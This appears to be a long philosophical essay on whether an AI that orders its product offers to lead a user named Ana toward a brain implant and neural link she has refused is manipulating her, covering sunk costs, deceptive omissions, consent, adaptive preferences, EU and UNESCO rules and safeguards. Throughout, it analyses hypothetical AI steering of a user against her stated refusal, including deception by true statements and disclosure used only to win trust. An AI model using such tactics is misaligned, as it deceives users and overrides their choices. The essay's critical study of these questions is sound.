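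The verdict on consistency is less clear than it looks in the table. The doctor in the example shows that he will be upset if refused, whereas the AI only chooses an order that leaves Ana uncomfortable about refusing. This counts as pressure if it is enough to arrange for refusal to be unpleasant, but not if someone has to threaten or impose the unpleasantness. The trickery account applies if Ana wrongly believes that she owes it to the AI to agree, or if she knows she should refuse and can't bring herself to do it.

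Exploiting sunk costs is the clearest case of trickery, because past effort doesn't in itself make the implant worth having. But that effort may have produced something the implant can use. Suppose Ana spent six months training the stimulator, and the implant could use the same settings, which would take two weeks to recreate. Saving those two weeks is a good reason to prefer this implant to one that needs fresh training. The AI tricks her only if it relies on her treating all six months as a reason to get the implant.

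The learning column matters most because it shows no fault in four of the six rows. Ana has learned that the AI describes its products truthfully, which gives her good reason to believe what it tells her about the implant. A critic who calls the AI manipulative has to point to its indifference or to the hidden plan.

Gorin's second example comes close to this case. Green, a presidential candidate, cares only about global warming but knows voters won't elect her to deal with it. She adopts the most popular position on every other issue, argues well for each, wins, and then brings in climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively even if the popular positions were also the right ones. Ana's AI likewise offers a headband that is good for her to bring her closer to something she opposes. But Green's voters have no say over her climate policies once she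 is in office, whereas the AI has to ask Ana again before every step. "Trust Me" differs in another way, because the trust there was meant to make a lie believable, while Ana's trust leads only to an accurate description of an implant.

Much of the disagreement comes from locating the fault in different places. On the trickery account, the fault would lie in Ana's state of mind, and nothing is wrong with her state of mind in the learning case. On the indifference account, the fault lies in how the AI chose its method, since it would have made her feel guilty instead if guilt had worked better. Both can be right. Klenk separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and says that his definition covers only the first. Ana's consent to the implant could therefore be sound even though the AI deserves criticism for how it obtained that consent.

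In practice, several processes would probably operate at once. Some philosophers think that manipulation has no exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Shlomo Cohen's view that it is a cluster of features, each of which can be present to different degrees. These features include exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, affecting the person in unwanted ways, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. On this view, a sequence that works mainly through sunk costs is more manipulative than one that works mainly through learning, but there is no sharp line between them.

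### What the AI does not tell her

An offer is honest, as defined here, if whoever makes it states that offer's terms, risks and effects. The AI's reason for offering the headband first is none of these, so the AI can omit it without making any offer dishonest. Omitting it could still deceive Ana about something else.

Omissions can deceive. One of Noggle's cases is a charity that collects for a good cause but doesn't mention that most of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries. On his account, deliberately leaving out a relevant fact is manipulation, because the donor should have been thinking about that fact. The charity's overheads are relevant because they change what a donation buys. The AI's plan doesn't change what the headband does, so Ana could reasonably say the plan makes no difference to whether she wants to sleep better.

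But the plan does affect what she should conclude from her experience. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the AI will be honest throughout or that it will mislead her about the implant. If a misleading AI would have described each earlier product accurately only half the time, three accurate descriptions raise the probability that this one is honest from 50% to 89%:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.5³) ≈ 0.89

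A misleading AI that was trying to win Ana's trust would describe all three accurately, like the man in "Trust Me". The accurate descriptions would then not help her work out which kind of AI she was dealing with, and the probability would stay at 50%. Ana's AI is honest about the implant too, so trusting it does not mislead her. But without knowing why it started small, she can't tell how far her evidence supports that trust or her conclusions about her own tastes.

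What Ana already believes also affects whether the silence is deceptive. If she has never wondered about the order, the AI has not given her a false belief about it. If she assumes that the AI started with the headband for her safety, as a doctor might start with a low dose, she is wrong. An AI that can predict her answers could probably also predict that she was likely to assume this. It would encourage the mistake by presenting itself as her adviser, whereas she would expect a salesman to have thought about what she might buy next. If she asked why the headband came first and the AI answered only that many people like to begin there, it would be deceiving her with a true statement.

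*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) takes the stricter view that deception and a lack of transparency always bypass a person's capacity to decide rationally. "Always" seems too strong, because an AI that picked the order of its offers at random and didn't mention it would be no more open about its method, but it would not have bypassed anything. Silence matters when the person would want to take the missing fact into account. In Klenk's summary, Gorin proposes a similar norm, that people should not hide their intentions when those intentions bear on the other person's interests. Ana has said that she doesn't want the link, so a plan to bring her to it plainly bears on her interests.

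Suppose instead that the AI tells her on the first day that it is offering the headband because people who accept it are more likely to accept the link later. How much this helps depends on the process:

- **Self-perception:** she can now allow for the fact that the AI chose offers she was likely to accept. But she needs to remember this when she considers the implant, perhaps years later, so the AI would have to say it again with each offer.
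- **Pressure to be consistent:** knowing why she feels awkward doesn't necessarily make it easier to refuse. The daughter who cancelled her trip knew exactly why her father was complaining.
- **Sunk costs:** a warning might help her ignore what she has spent, though many people who know about the sunk-cost effect still feel the pull of it.
- **Learning:** disclosure should make little difference, because the headband still works as the AI said.

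Disclosure removes the secrecy and may prevent some of the trickery, but it doesn't remove pressure or show that the AI cares about her reasons. An AI trained to get acceptances could learn to reveal its plan because openness makes people trust it, and it would stop as soon as openness lost it a sale.

Some influence is more disturbing because it is open. Klenk describes Zaire, who works in online marketing and sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty. She knows precisely how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. The philosopher Allen Wood finds it more appalling than reassuring that advertisers can manipulate people without deceiving them. Telling Ana about the plan gives her a fairer chance to resist it, but the AI could keep using whatever she finds hard to resist.

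### The case for starting small

The AI's defenders can point out that many respectable people do the same thing. A teacher starts a six-year-old on addition without asking whether she wants to learn calculus. A therapist treating a fear of spiders may use graded exposure, in which the patient looks at a photograph of a spider, then at a spider in a jar, and eventually holds one. Software companies offer a free month. All of them choose the first step partly because it makes people more willing to take the next.

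Starting small can also be the considerate choice. If the AI offered the link on the first day, Ana would have to decide about the most drastic change with the least evidence. The sequence lets her test the AI's honesty on a headband, which she can take off, before she trusts it about surgery. She can also refuse at any of the five steps and keep what she has already accepted. Requiring the AI to avoid this order would seem to make her decision harder.

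The AI's defenders may also argue that no order is neutral. Five offers can come in 120 orders, and any of them might affect what Ana accepts. Offering everything at once doesn't avoid the problem, because a list has a first item and a large package may put people off the small things in it. They may conclude that since the AI has to influence Ana somehow, it can't be wrong to do so deliberately.

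The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this argument with an example. Jones is going to a job interview on an underground train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He takes advantage of the crowding to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. This bump isn't excused just because some bumping was unavoidable. Similarly, the AI isn't shown to be entitled to choose an order for its effect just because every order has some effect.

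The story shows that deliberate influence isn't acceptable merely because some influence is inevitable. It doesn't prove that the AI has done anything wrong, because Jones harms his rival, whereas the headband helps Ana. The AI could instead put the offers in the order that best helps Ana understand them, ask her which she wants to hear about, or choose an order at random. Each of these would still influence her, but the AI wouldn't have chosen it to get her to accept more offers.

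Another defence is that the AI changes only Ana's circumstances, not her mind, but this doesn't fit three of the four versions. In those, the order of the offers works by changing how Ana sees herself, how awkward she feels or what she thinks she would be wasting. Noggle doesn't count it as manipulation when someone boxes a person in by limiting her options, which he compares to herding cattle rather than riding a horse. Choosing which product is on offer this month might seem more like herding, but a change in circumstances can also be a way to change someone's mind. Iago has a handkerchief turn up in the wrong place in order to change what Othello believes.

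The comparisons with teaching and therapy are stronger, but in those cases either the person understands where the steps are leading or the later steps require the early ones. The patient has asked for help with her fear and knows that she will end up holding a spider. Nobody can do calculus without arithmetic, whereas Ana could have a link without ever having worn a headband. The free month is like the therapy case, because customers know what it is for.

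This doesn't cover every case, since a six-year-old doesn't know where arithmetic leads. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children on his definition, because they choose whatever gets a child to put on her coat rather than what helps her see why she needs it, but he suspects that this is often permissible. He also accepts that much selling is manipulative, but denies that all manipulation is wrong. A free trial may therefore count as mildly manipulative and still be a perfectly good way to sell software.

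Philosophers disagree about when manipulation is wrong. On a common view, it always counts against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving, who uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Irving may be right to do it, though it would have been better to find another way. Sophie Gibert argues instead that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. On her view, a critic of Ana's AI has to say which of Ana's rights it has violated. The most likely candidate is her right to decide what happens to her own body and mind, and the AI violates that right only if the order of the offers makes her consent invalid.

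### Three tests and where each fails

If neither the honesty of the offers nor the need to start somewhere settles whether a sequence is manipulative, a test might help. There are three natural candidates.

One test for manipulation is whether the person would object if she learned the plan. Ana probably would, while a patient being treated for a fear of spiders can hear the whole plan without minding. But some people object to harmless plans. Suppose a gym instructor starts a new member on light weights partly because beginners who start light are more likely to come back. If the member found out, he might resent being predicted like this, even though light weights were right for him and nobody misled him.

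The test can also miss manipulation. Once Ana has a link that helps form her thoughts, she might hear about the plan and be glad it worked, but her approval would be poor evidence because the link may have helped produce it. Asking her on the first day avoids this problem, but she would then have to judge the plan without anything she might learn from the products.

**Would she accept the whole thing at once?** Ana wouldn't, which suggests that the small steps are bypassing her judgement. But people can also refuse the whole because they don't yet know what it is like. Most children at a first piano lesson would refuse ten years of daily practice, yet some come to love the piano, and their teachers haven't manipulated them by starting with one short tune.

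Someone who would have accepted the whole at once can still be a target of manipulation. Suppose a man would have taken the link on the first day, but the AI wrongly predicts that he is reluctant and spends two years giving him products that make him feel indebted to it. He passes the test, but the AI has treated him just as it would have treated someone who didn't want the link.

**Would the order be the same if it did not raise acceptance?** This question directly tests why the AI chose the order. A doctor who starts with a low dose to check for side effects would do so even if it didn't make patients more willing to continue. Without that effect, Ana's AI would have no reason to begin with the headband.

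A good therapist can fail this test, though. She may start with a photograph of a spider only because patients who start with a live one walk out, and she would skip the photograph if it didn't make them more willing to go on. Her patients came to her for help going on, so they share her reason for choosing the order.

An AI can also pass the test and still manipulate. Suppose the law required everyone to use a stimulator for a year before having an implant, so the order would be the same whether or not it made people more likely to accept the implant. If the AI truthfully reminded Ana of her year's work every time she hesitated, it would still be using her reluctance to waste that work.

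Klenk suggests a related test, under which a method is manipulative if someone would have chosen it even if it had not revealed any reasons. His example is the reminders sent by the meditation app Headspace, which are manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app. (In the paper, the answer that shows this is "no", but by the paper's own definition it should be "yes".) The therapist does better on Klenk's test, because the photograph helps her patients find out that they can look at a spider without coming to harm. If it didn't teach them that, she would have less reason to use it. But the test also wrongly counts the job applicant's good suit as manipulative, since most applicants would wear one whether or not it gave the employer a reason to hire them.

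The tests are still useful as evidence. The patient fails the tests about accepting the whole and the reason for the order, but she would not object to the plan, because she chose its goal. Ana's case fails all three. Even so, in the version where she only learns that the products are good, she would object to the AI's purpose, not to her own reasons for accepting the implant.

The choice itself isn't evidence of manipulation under any of these tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the literary scholar Sarah Skwire accuses the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller of calling certain sales practices manipulative in their book *Phishing for Phools* because customers make choices that the two economists find irrational. She sees this as contempt for the decisions of poorer people. Someone horrified by brain implants might similarly be sure that nobody would accept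 one freely. If Ana accepts hers, a critic still has to show how the order of the offers affected her decision.

### Manipulation without human intentions

Several of these accounts assume that the manipulator has beliefs and intentions. Klenk gives the example of a health assistant that looks at someone's purchases and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." On Noggle's account, this is manipulative if the assistant thinks so much shame is inappropriate and tries to produce it anyway. An assistant that has no view about when people should feel ashamed cannot manipulate anyone in this sense, even if it makes many people miserable.

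The result is odd when two systems behave identically. One AI might recognise that Ana's worry about wasted months is a mistake and plan to exploit it, while another has learned only that people in her position accept the implant more often. Both make the same offers in the same order, with the same effect on her, but only the first AI is trying to lead her astray.

Even among people, manipulation may not require a conscious plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously mean to make them feel guilty, but she is plausibly manipulating them into feeling guilty. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets her to do it. Requiring more than this would also imply that young children can't manipulate their parents,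 and most parents would disagree with that.

The encyclopedia lists several possible answers to whether machines can manipulate. Manipulation may need no state of mind at all, or it may need intentions, in which case machines without them can't manipulate. Some philosophers take a middle position and say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is only like manipulation. Klenk looks for a lack of concern with how the influence works. One could also blame the designers if they took too little care to stop a system from finding manipulative methods by itself. Carroll and colleagues describe possible notions of machine manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, rather than intent alone.

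Indifference describes the AI in the earlier two-step example very well, because its training never rewarded it for giving the customer reasons. If a human salesman worked this way, we would say he didn't care why the customer bought the product. A critic can say something similar about the AI's training without claiming that the AI has feelings or plans like ours.

Klenk suggests that machines may be unable to avoid manipulation, because most of them can't grasp causes, let alone understand what a reason is. That claim is now outdated, since current language models can explain why an implant would suit one person and not another, and can change their advice when the reasons change. Whether an AI manipulates depends on whether those reasons affect which offer it makes. An AI could explain the case for and against a stimulator very well to Ana, and still have chosen to offer it that month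 only because she was likely to accept.

Researchers could test whether an AI's choice of sequence depends on people's reasons for accepting, without settling whether the AI has intentions. They could let it choose between two orders for its offers that lead to the same number of acceptances, only one of which helps people understand the products. An AI that takes people's reasons into account would choose the informative order, while an indifferent one would show no preference. Researchers could then lower the number of acceptances that the informative order produces and measure how many the AI would give up to keep using it.

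The company that sells the products is different because people run it. If its managers know that training on acceptances can produce sequences of offers that exploit sunk costs, and they don't check, Baron's description of recklessness fits them well. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* similarly warns that generative AI raises the risk that people will manipulate others unwittingly and without meaning harm.

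Ordinary people seem to care about intent when they judge such chains of influence. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw found that when someone does something immoral in a situation another person brought about, people's judgements of the one who acted depend on whether the other person intended the act. They attribute this to a change in how people think about what caused the act. If the same pattern holds for Ana, people might see her acceptance as less her own doing when an AI planned for it than when the same offers reached her by chance. But accepting an implant isn't immoral, and the experiments don't show whether people would regard a trained system's goal as an intention.

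The AI's intentions may matter less for Ana's consent than for blame. Suppose the five products had simply come onto the market in this order, and she accepted the implant because she couldn't bear to waste her work on the stimulator. Nobody would have manipulated her, but her decision would rest on the same mistake. A surgeon checking whether she had thought properly about the operation would need to ask about that mistake in either case.

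## Offering steps towards an enhancement someone has refused

The AI would need Ana's consent to fit the link even if she had never mentioned it. So if her outright "never" adds anything, it limits what the AI may offer her.

### What the refusal forbids

On a narrow reading, the refusal only rules out offering the link. The AI could still use the headband, the drug, the stimulator and the implant to lead her to ask for the link herself.

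On a broad reading, it rules out every offer that makes the link more likely. Ana would then lose her good nights, although her refusal had nothing to do with sleep. It would also rule out offering her a job at a neurotechnology company.

A better reading is that it rules out offers made because they lead to the link. Suppose a man tells his friends he will never drink again. They can still invite him to weddings, where he is more likely to drink than at home. But a friend who keeps suggesting pubs, hoping he will give in, isn't respecting his decision, even if the pubs serve good food.

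This reading depends on the AI's purpose, which is hard to observe, but the company can control what it rewards. If the AI got no reward for selling the link to a customer who had refused it outright, it would have no reason to lead her towards it. The company could check this by running a copy of the system that has no link to sell. If both systems make Ana the same offers at the same times, the link isn't influencing the offers.

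The refusal limits only the AI, so Ana can still ask about the link whenever she likes. Her reasons for refusing also affect what news would justify raising it again. Someone who turned down an implant for fear of infection would probably want to hear that the risk had gone, but Ana objects to a machine taking part in her thinking, and safer surgery wouldn't change that. Where her refusal is unclear, as with the stimulator and the implant, the AI should ask what she meant rather than choose the interpretation that permits a sale.

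Philosophers disagree about whether people have special rights over life-changing choices like this one. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, argues that people have a moral right to discover who they will become by making such choices, and that others need a strong reason to interfere. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends a right to decline such experiences and so affirm the life one has already chosen. Duarte d′Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, reply to Akhlaghi that talk of a special new right obscures the point it is meant to explain. If both rights exist, Ana's sister shouldn't stop her from choosing the link, and the AI shouldn't try to get around her refusal.

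### Consent to the parts and to the whole

Doctors don't rely only on a patient's consent to each step. A surgeon who plans to remove an infected artificial knee and fit a new one weeks later explains both operations before the first, then asks for consent again before the second. This practice weakens the argument that the AI's offers are acceptable because Ana consents to every step, including the link.

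In clinical trials, researchers describe the whole course of the trial before anyone joins, and participants can leave at any time. Researchers must also pass on new findings that might affect a participant's willingness to continue. Ana's AI asks for her consent at every stage but doesn't describe the whole course at the start.

A person can consent to each part without consenting to the whole, because some effects come only from the combination. A patient who agrees to one scan after another may never have considered the total radiation dose. By the fifth offer, a single company might hold records of Ana's sleep, memory and brain signals, and she might rely on it for all three. The company could describe each product fully without mentioning these combined effects.

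Ana's point of comparison also changes. On the first day, she would have compared the link with her ordinary life, but at the fifth offer she compares it with life on a drug and three devices. Like Quinn's self-torturer, she could prefer each step to the one before and still prefer the beginning to the end. When the AI makes the last offer, it could compare the link with having none of the products and explain what going back would involve.

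If Ana hears all this and still accepts, it matters less that she hadn't consented to the whole enhancement earlier, because she is now agreeing to what she refused. The more important question is then whether the steps have changed how she judges it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses love as an everyday example of gradual change. It can begin with a smile, then coffee, then dinner. No single step transforms the couple, but decades later they have become people they could not have imagined at the start. The entry discusses whether each small step could be rational even if a single leap could not. If so, the sequence has an advantage for Ana, who never has to jump into the unknown. But there may also be no point at which she decides whether to become a different sort of person.

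### Approval after the change

Suppose that Ana gets the link and says she is glad. The company might argue that this justifies the sequence.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes what a person cares about and she can't know what it is like until she has it. The link could do both. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines Dracula offering someone the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already accepted say it is wonderful, but the bite may have changed what they want. Praise from happy users of the link would be doubtful evidence for the same reason.

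Ana might also have been just as glad without the link. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that asking whether people are better off by their own judgment gives no single answer when they might be happy with either choice. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins (2018) quotes a simpler example from Sunstein. Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan, and she prefers it. If it had enrolled her in a different plan, she would have preferred that one.

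A survey of California electricity customers, described in *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), found something similar. One group had reliable service and the other had cheaper, less reliable service, and both were offered six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's service. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable service. If people tend to approve of whatever they have, Ana's approval of the link is weak evidence that she was right to accept it.

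Philosophers call preferences adaptive when they adjust to circumstances. Jon Elster's standard example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Ana might come to like the link for a related reason, because regretting something inside her own skull is unpleasant.

The circularity objection is stronger still. The link helps form Ana's thoughts, including the thought that she is glad to have it, so the company would be citing approval that its own product may have produced. Suppose 95% of people would approve of a link that was good for them, and 90% would approve of one that was bad for them. Someone who began with even odds that the link was good should raise the probability only to about 51% on hearing that Ana approves:

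0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Defenders can answer that education also shapes the standards by which people later judge it, yet few people conclude that we should stop educating the young. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that students can enter an elite university with no wish to protect the elite and leave as members with an interest in protecting it.

This reply shows that approval isn't worthless just because the process helped to produce it. But it is also a reason to be wary of what graduates say about their universities. Approval is better evidence when the process leaves people able to disapprove, and plenty of educated people criticise their schooling. If 80% of people approved of a good education and 30% approved of a bad one, a person's approval would raise the probability that their education was good from 50% to about 73%. The company would need to show that people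 with a bad link can tell that it is bad.

Children also have to grow up somehow, and teaching a six-year-old arithmetic doesn't override a considered refusal. Adult students usually want to change. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes someone who takes up wine tasting with only a vague idea of what she hopes to appreciate, and argues that her early steps can be rational because she is working towards something she can't yet grasp. This argument doesn't apply to Ana, because she isn't trying to appreciate the link.

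Some people try to bind their later selves. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears it will corrupt him. The socialist tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Ana could make a similar statement about the link, but it would be harsh to hold her to it forever. If she has the link and wants to keep it, her old refusal doesn't entitle anyone to take it out. Her present wishes can settle what should happen to her now, but they don't show that the AI was right to lead her to accept the link.

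### Predicting what she would want

The AI might instead justify the sequence in advance by predicting that Ana would want the link if she thought about it properly. Philosophers call such a hypothetical want an extrapolated preference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should follow what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

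The prediction about Ana depends on which kind of reflection the AI assumes. She might reject the link after a year of reading but accept it after a year with the implant. If the AI chooses the second kind because it leads her to accept, its reasoning is circular.

It also needs evidence from people like her. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people with the link are glad to have it. Only 20 of the 1,000 had once refused it outright, and eight of those 20 are glad. The AI could truthfully quote a 90% approval rate, even though the rate among people who had refused, as Ana has, is 40%. Even 40% could be too high, since it leaves out everyone who refused and never changed their mind. The philosopher Sarah Moss makes a related point about childbirth, that someone can't apply a general figure to herself unless she can rule out belonging to a group with a different figure.

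Even a correct forecast doesn't settle whose preferences should count. Sebo and Paul (2019) ask whether a rational decision should rest only on a person's present preferences or also defer to those she expects to have later. Richard Pettigrew proposes weighing both. If Ana now rates the link at −10 and would later rate it at +4, accepting the link comes out better only if her later rating gets more than two and a half times the weight of her present one. Giving each year of life equal weight would tend to favour a young person's later self. Paul objects that this method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people.

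The AI could tell Ana its forecast instead of secretly acting on it. She could then ask how it reached the figure and decide how much weight to give it. The AI should still be modest about what the figure means, because even if it knows how often people are glad, that doesn't tell Ana what it would be like to be one of them. Akhlaghi says that if we give someone reasons as though we knew better than she does what an experience would be like for her, we disrespect her right to find out for herself.

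### Safeguards and what each one counters

Naming the refused enhancement as the goal before the first offer would counter mistaken self-perception and misplaced trust, but it might add to social pressure. Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain found in 2013 that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

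Asking Ana about the link before offering the headband would give her a record of her view before any product could influence it. When the AI offered the implant, she could compare that view with her current one instead of inferring her attitude from recent purchases. But asking about the link and then offering something smaller looks much like door-in-the-face. An independent person could reduce this risk by asking about her wishes well before the first offer, without requesting anything.

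A waiting period between Ana's acceptance and the operation would help her, since she could notice that she had agreed out of awkwardness or on a bad day. A long gap between offers may instead help the sequencer, as two days did in the experiment by Chartrand and colleagues. In the earlier example about timing, the AI raised a person's chance of accepting the link from 1% to 10% by picking the right day. If the person had to confirm on a random later day, and the two answers were independent, the chance of accepting both times would be 0.1%. In practice the first yes might make the person feel committed, so whoever asks for confirmation should explain that the first yes no longer counts.

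Reversible steps let Ana learn from a mistake without living with it. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests easing into big decisions, as couples do when they live together before marrying. But Paul points out that undoing an action may not undo what the experience did to the person. Surgeons could remove an implant after three years, but by then Ana might have forgotten how to plan her own week. Going without it for a month each year would maintain that skill and let her judge the implant while it was off. Refunds would also reduce sunk costs. But easy reversal makes each step more tempting, which also helps a sequencer.

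A ban on repeated asking would stop the AI from getting a yes through persistence alone. After an outright refusal, only Ana could reopen the subject. The AI could keep an up-to-date page about the link for her to read if she wanted, without sending reminders.

An independent adviser could counter her feeling that she owes the AI a yes, because the low-ball tactic in Burger and Petty's experiment stopped working when a different researcher made the second request. A second copy of the same AI would add little, because it wouldn't be independent. A human adviser might dislike implants, though, and steer her away from them.

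#### Words for refusing

Another safeguard is to give people words for saying no. Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, asked participants to unlock their phones and hand them to an experimenter, who would take the phones out of the room "to check for some things". The experimenter told everyone they could refuse without affecting their payment or participation, but gave only some of them words for refusing, such as "I'd rather not".

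| Study | People | How free they felt to refuse (1 to 7): told they could / given words | Handed over the phone: told they could / given words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 174 | 4.25 / 4.71 | 80% / 70% |
| Pilot for study 2 | 38 | 3.88 / 4.89 | 95% / 58% |
| Study 2 | 323 | 4.51 / 4.83 | 83% / 78% |

People given the words felt freer each time, but it is less certain that the words changed what they did. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as study 1's about one time in seven, and one as large as study 2's about one time in five. The pilot's large gap came from only 38 people, and it shrank to five points when the researchers repeated the procedure with 323. The combined result of the two main studies falls just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.053). If the words do reduce agreement, they probably do so by only a few percentage points.

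These results also show a weakness in the idea of an honest offer. Everyone in the experiment could refuse without penalty, and most still gave a stranger their unlocked phone. Schlund and colleagues cite earlier research in which reminding people that they could refuse did little to make them feel freer, and a review that found such reminders tend to increase compliance. If the AI told Ana at every step that she was free to refuse, it could be using another persuasive technique.

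Giving her the words might be better, but a company could like that method for the wrong reason. The researchers note that charities would probably welcome a way to make people feel freer without losing many donations. An AI trained on acceptances could adopt the method for the same reason, and Ana would then feel freer but be just as likely to accept.

### What current rules cover

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a law against manipulative sequences. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, adds that significant harm must be reasonably likely. A separate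 ban covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation, but nothing suggests that Ana is.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these bans, though Wiggin, another law firm, notes that they aren't binding. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 24*, the guidelines treat a technique as subliminal when people are unaware of the influence, how it works or what it does to them. A broad reading could cover offers made in an order whose effect Ana doesn't notice. But Freshfields' example is an image hidden inside another image, which is very different from a headband she chose to buy.

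A sequence that exploited sunk costs would be more likely to count as manipulative under Article 5 than one that worked by learning, because exploiting sunk costs distorts Ana's decision. Even then, a regulator would have to show likely harm, which is difficult if the implant is safe and she says she likes it. It is also arguable whether an AI acts "purposefully" if it learned how to order its offers from which ones were accepted. Paul, Weiss describes both bans as concerned with covert influence, so a company that disclosed its plan might escape them even if its offers were still awkward for Ana to refuse.

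Cooling-off rights give customers time to change their minds. In the United States, a federal rule gives people three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. Customers in the EU usually have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase. These rights would let Ana return a headband bought in haste. They would do little about a sequence of offers lasting years, because each purchase starts its own short cancellation period and a refund would not reverse an operation.

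The rules most directly about enhancement aren't binding. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. According to UNESCO's summary, it covers wearable devices that regulate sleep, so it would probably apply to Ana's headband as well as her implant. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that UNESCO asks states to prohibit any direct or indirect pressure on people to use neurotechnological enhancement. A sequence of offers that worked by making refusal awkward might count as indirect pressure, but one that worked by showing Ana that the products were good probably wouldn't. UNESCO also asks states to restrict the use of neural data for nudging. This would matter once Ana had a stimulator, because the AI could otherwise use her brain signals to time its next offer.

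OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, and counts psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts as steering. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases, and treats influence that the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Ana's AI would fall short of both standards if it hid its plan. But these documents guide training and don't guarantee behaviour.

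### The cost of caution

Every safeguard will keep some people from a change they would have valued. Ana may be one of them, and she may have refused more from habit than from reflection. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are, and they suspect it causes much of the opposition to enhancement. In one experiment they describe, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, although roughly half should have received the gift they liked less.

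Their reversal test is meant to detect the bias. When someone thinks raising some quality would be bad, we ask her whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks both would be bad, she needs to explain why the present level is best. For example, someone who objects to making people more intelligent probably doesn't want to make them less intelligent either. Few levels can be better than those on both sides, so it would be a coincidence if we were already at one of them.

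In Ana's case, the quality might be how much of her thinking a machine does. If she would like it to do less, perhaps by switching off her phone's suggestions, she passes the test. If machines do none of her thinking now, there is no lower level to consider and no coincidence to explain. But if she relies on her phone to find her way and wouldn't give that up, she has to explain why this amount of help is right and more would be wrong. She might answer that she can check a route against a map but couldn't check a thought that seemed to be her own.

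Bostrom and Ord apply the test to the consequences of a change and leave open whether other moral limits apply, so it doesn't settle an objection about who should be the author of Ana's thoughts. They also accept that it gives a less definite answer about very large changes. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

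In a second version, the double reversal test, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brains, and a permanent enhancement makes up for it. Years later the poison disappears. Hardly anyone would want to put it back to stop people becoming cleverer than before, which suggests the enhancement would have been good without the poison. Similarly, suppose a stroke damaged Ana's ability to plan, a link restored it, and her brain then recovered. If she would keep the link, she has some reason to want it now. She should answer before getting one, because afterwards the link would help form her answer.

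Bostrom and Ord extend this to a series of poisonings, each followed by an enhancement and a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than they are today. They ask when anyone should have stopped. Their challenge has the same structure as Ana's sequence, and the self-torturer case shows why it can't settle hers. Being unable to name the bad step doesn't prove that the end is good, especially if the steps change the person who judges them.

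Even if Ana's refusal does come from status quo bias, the AI could tell her so, openly put the reversal test to her once, and accept her answer. Some people would change their minds after that, and safeguards wouldn't stop them from getting the link. Safeguards would mainly disadvantage people who would have valued the link but would only ever have reached it if nobody told them where the earlier steps were leading. Nobody knows how many such people there are, and asking them couldn't settle it, because they would be judging the link after it had changed them.
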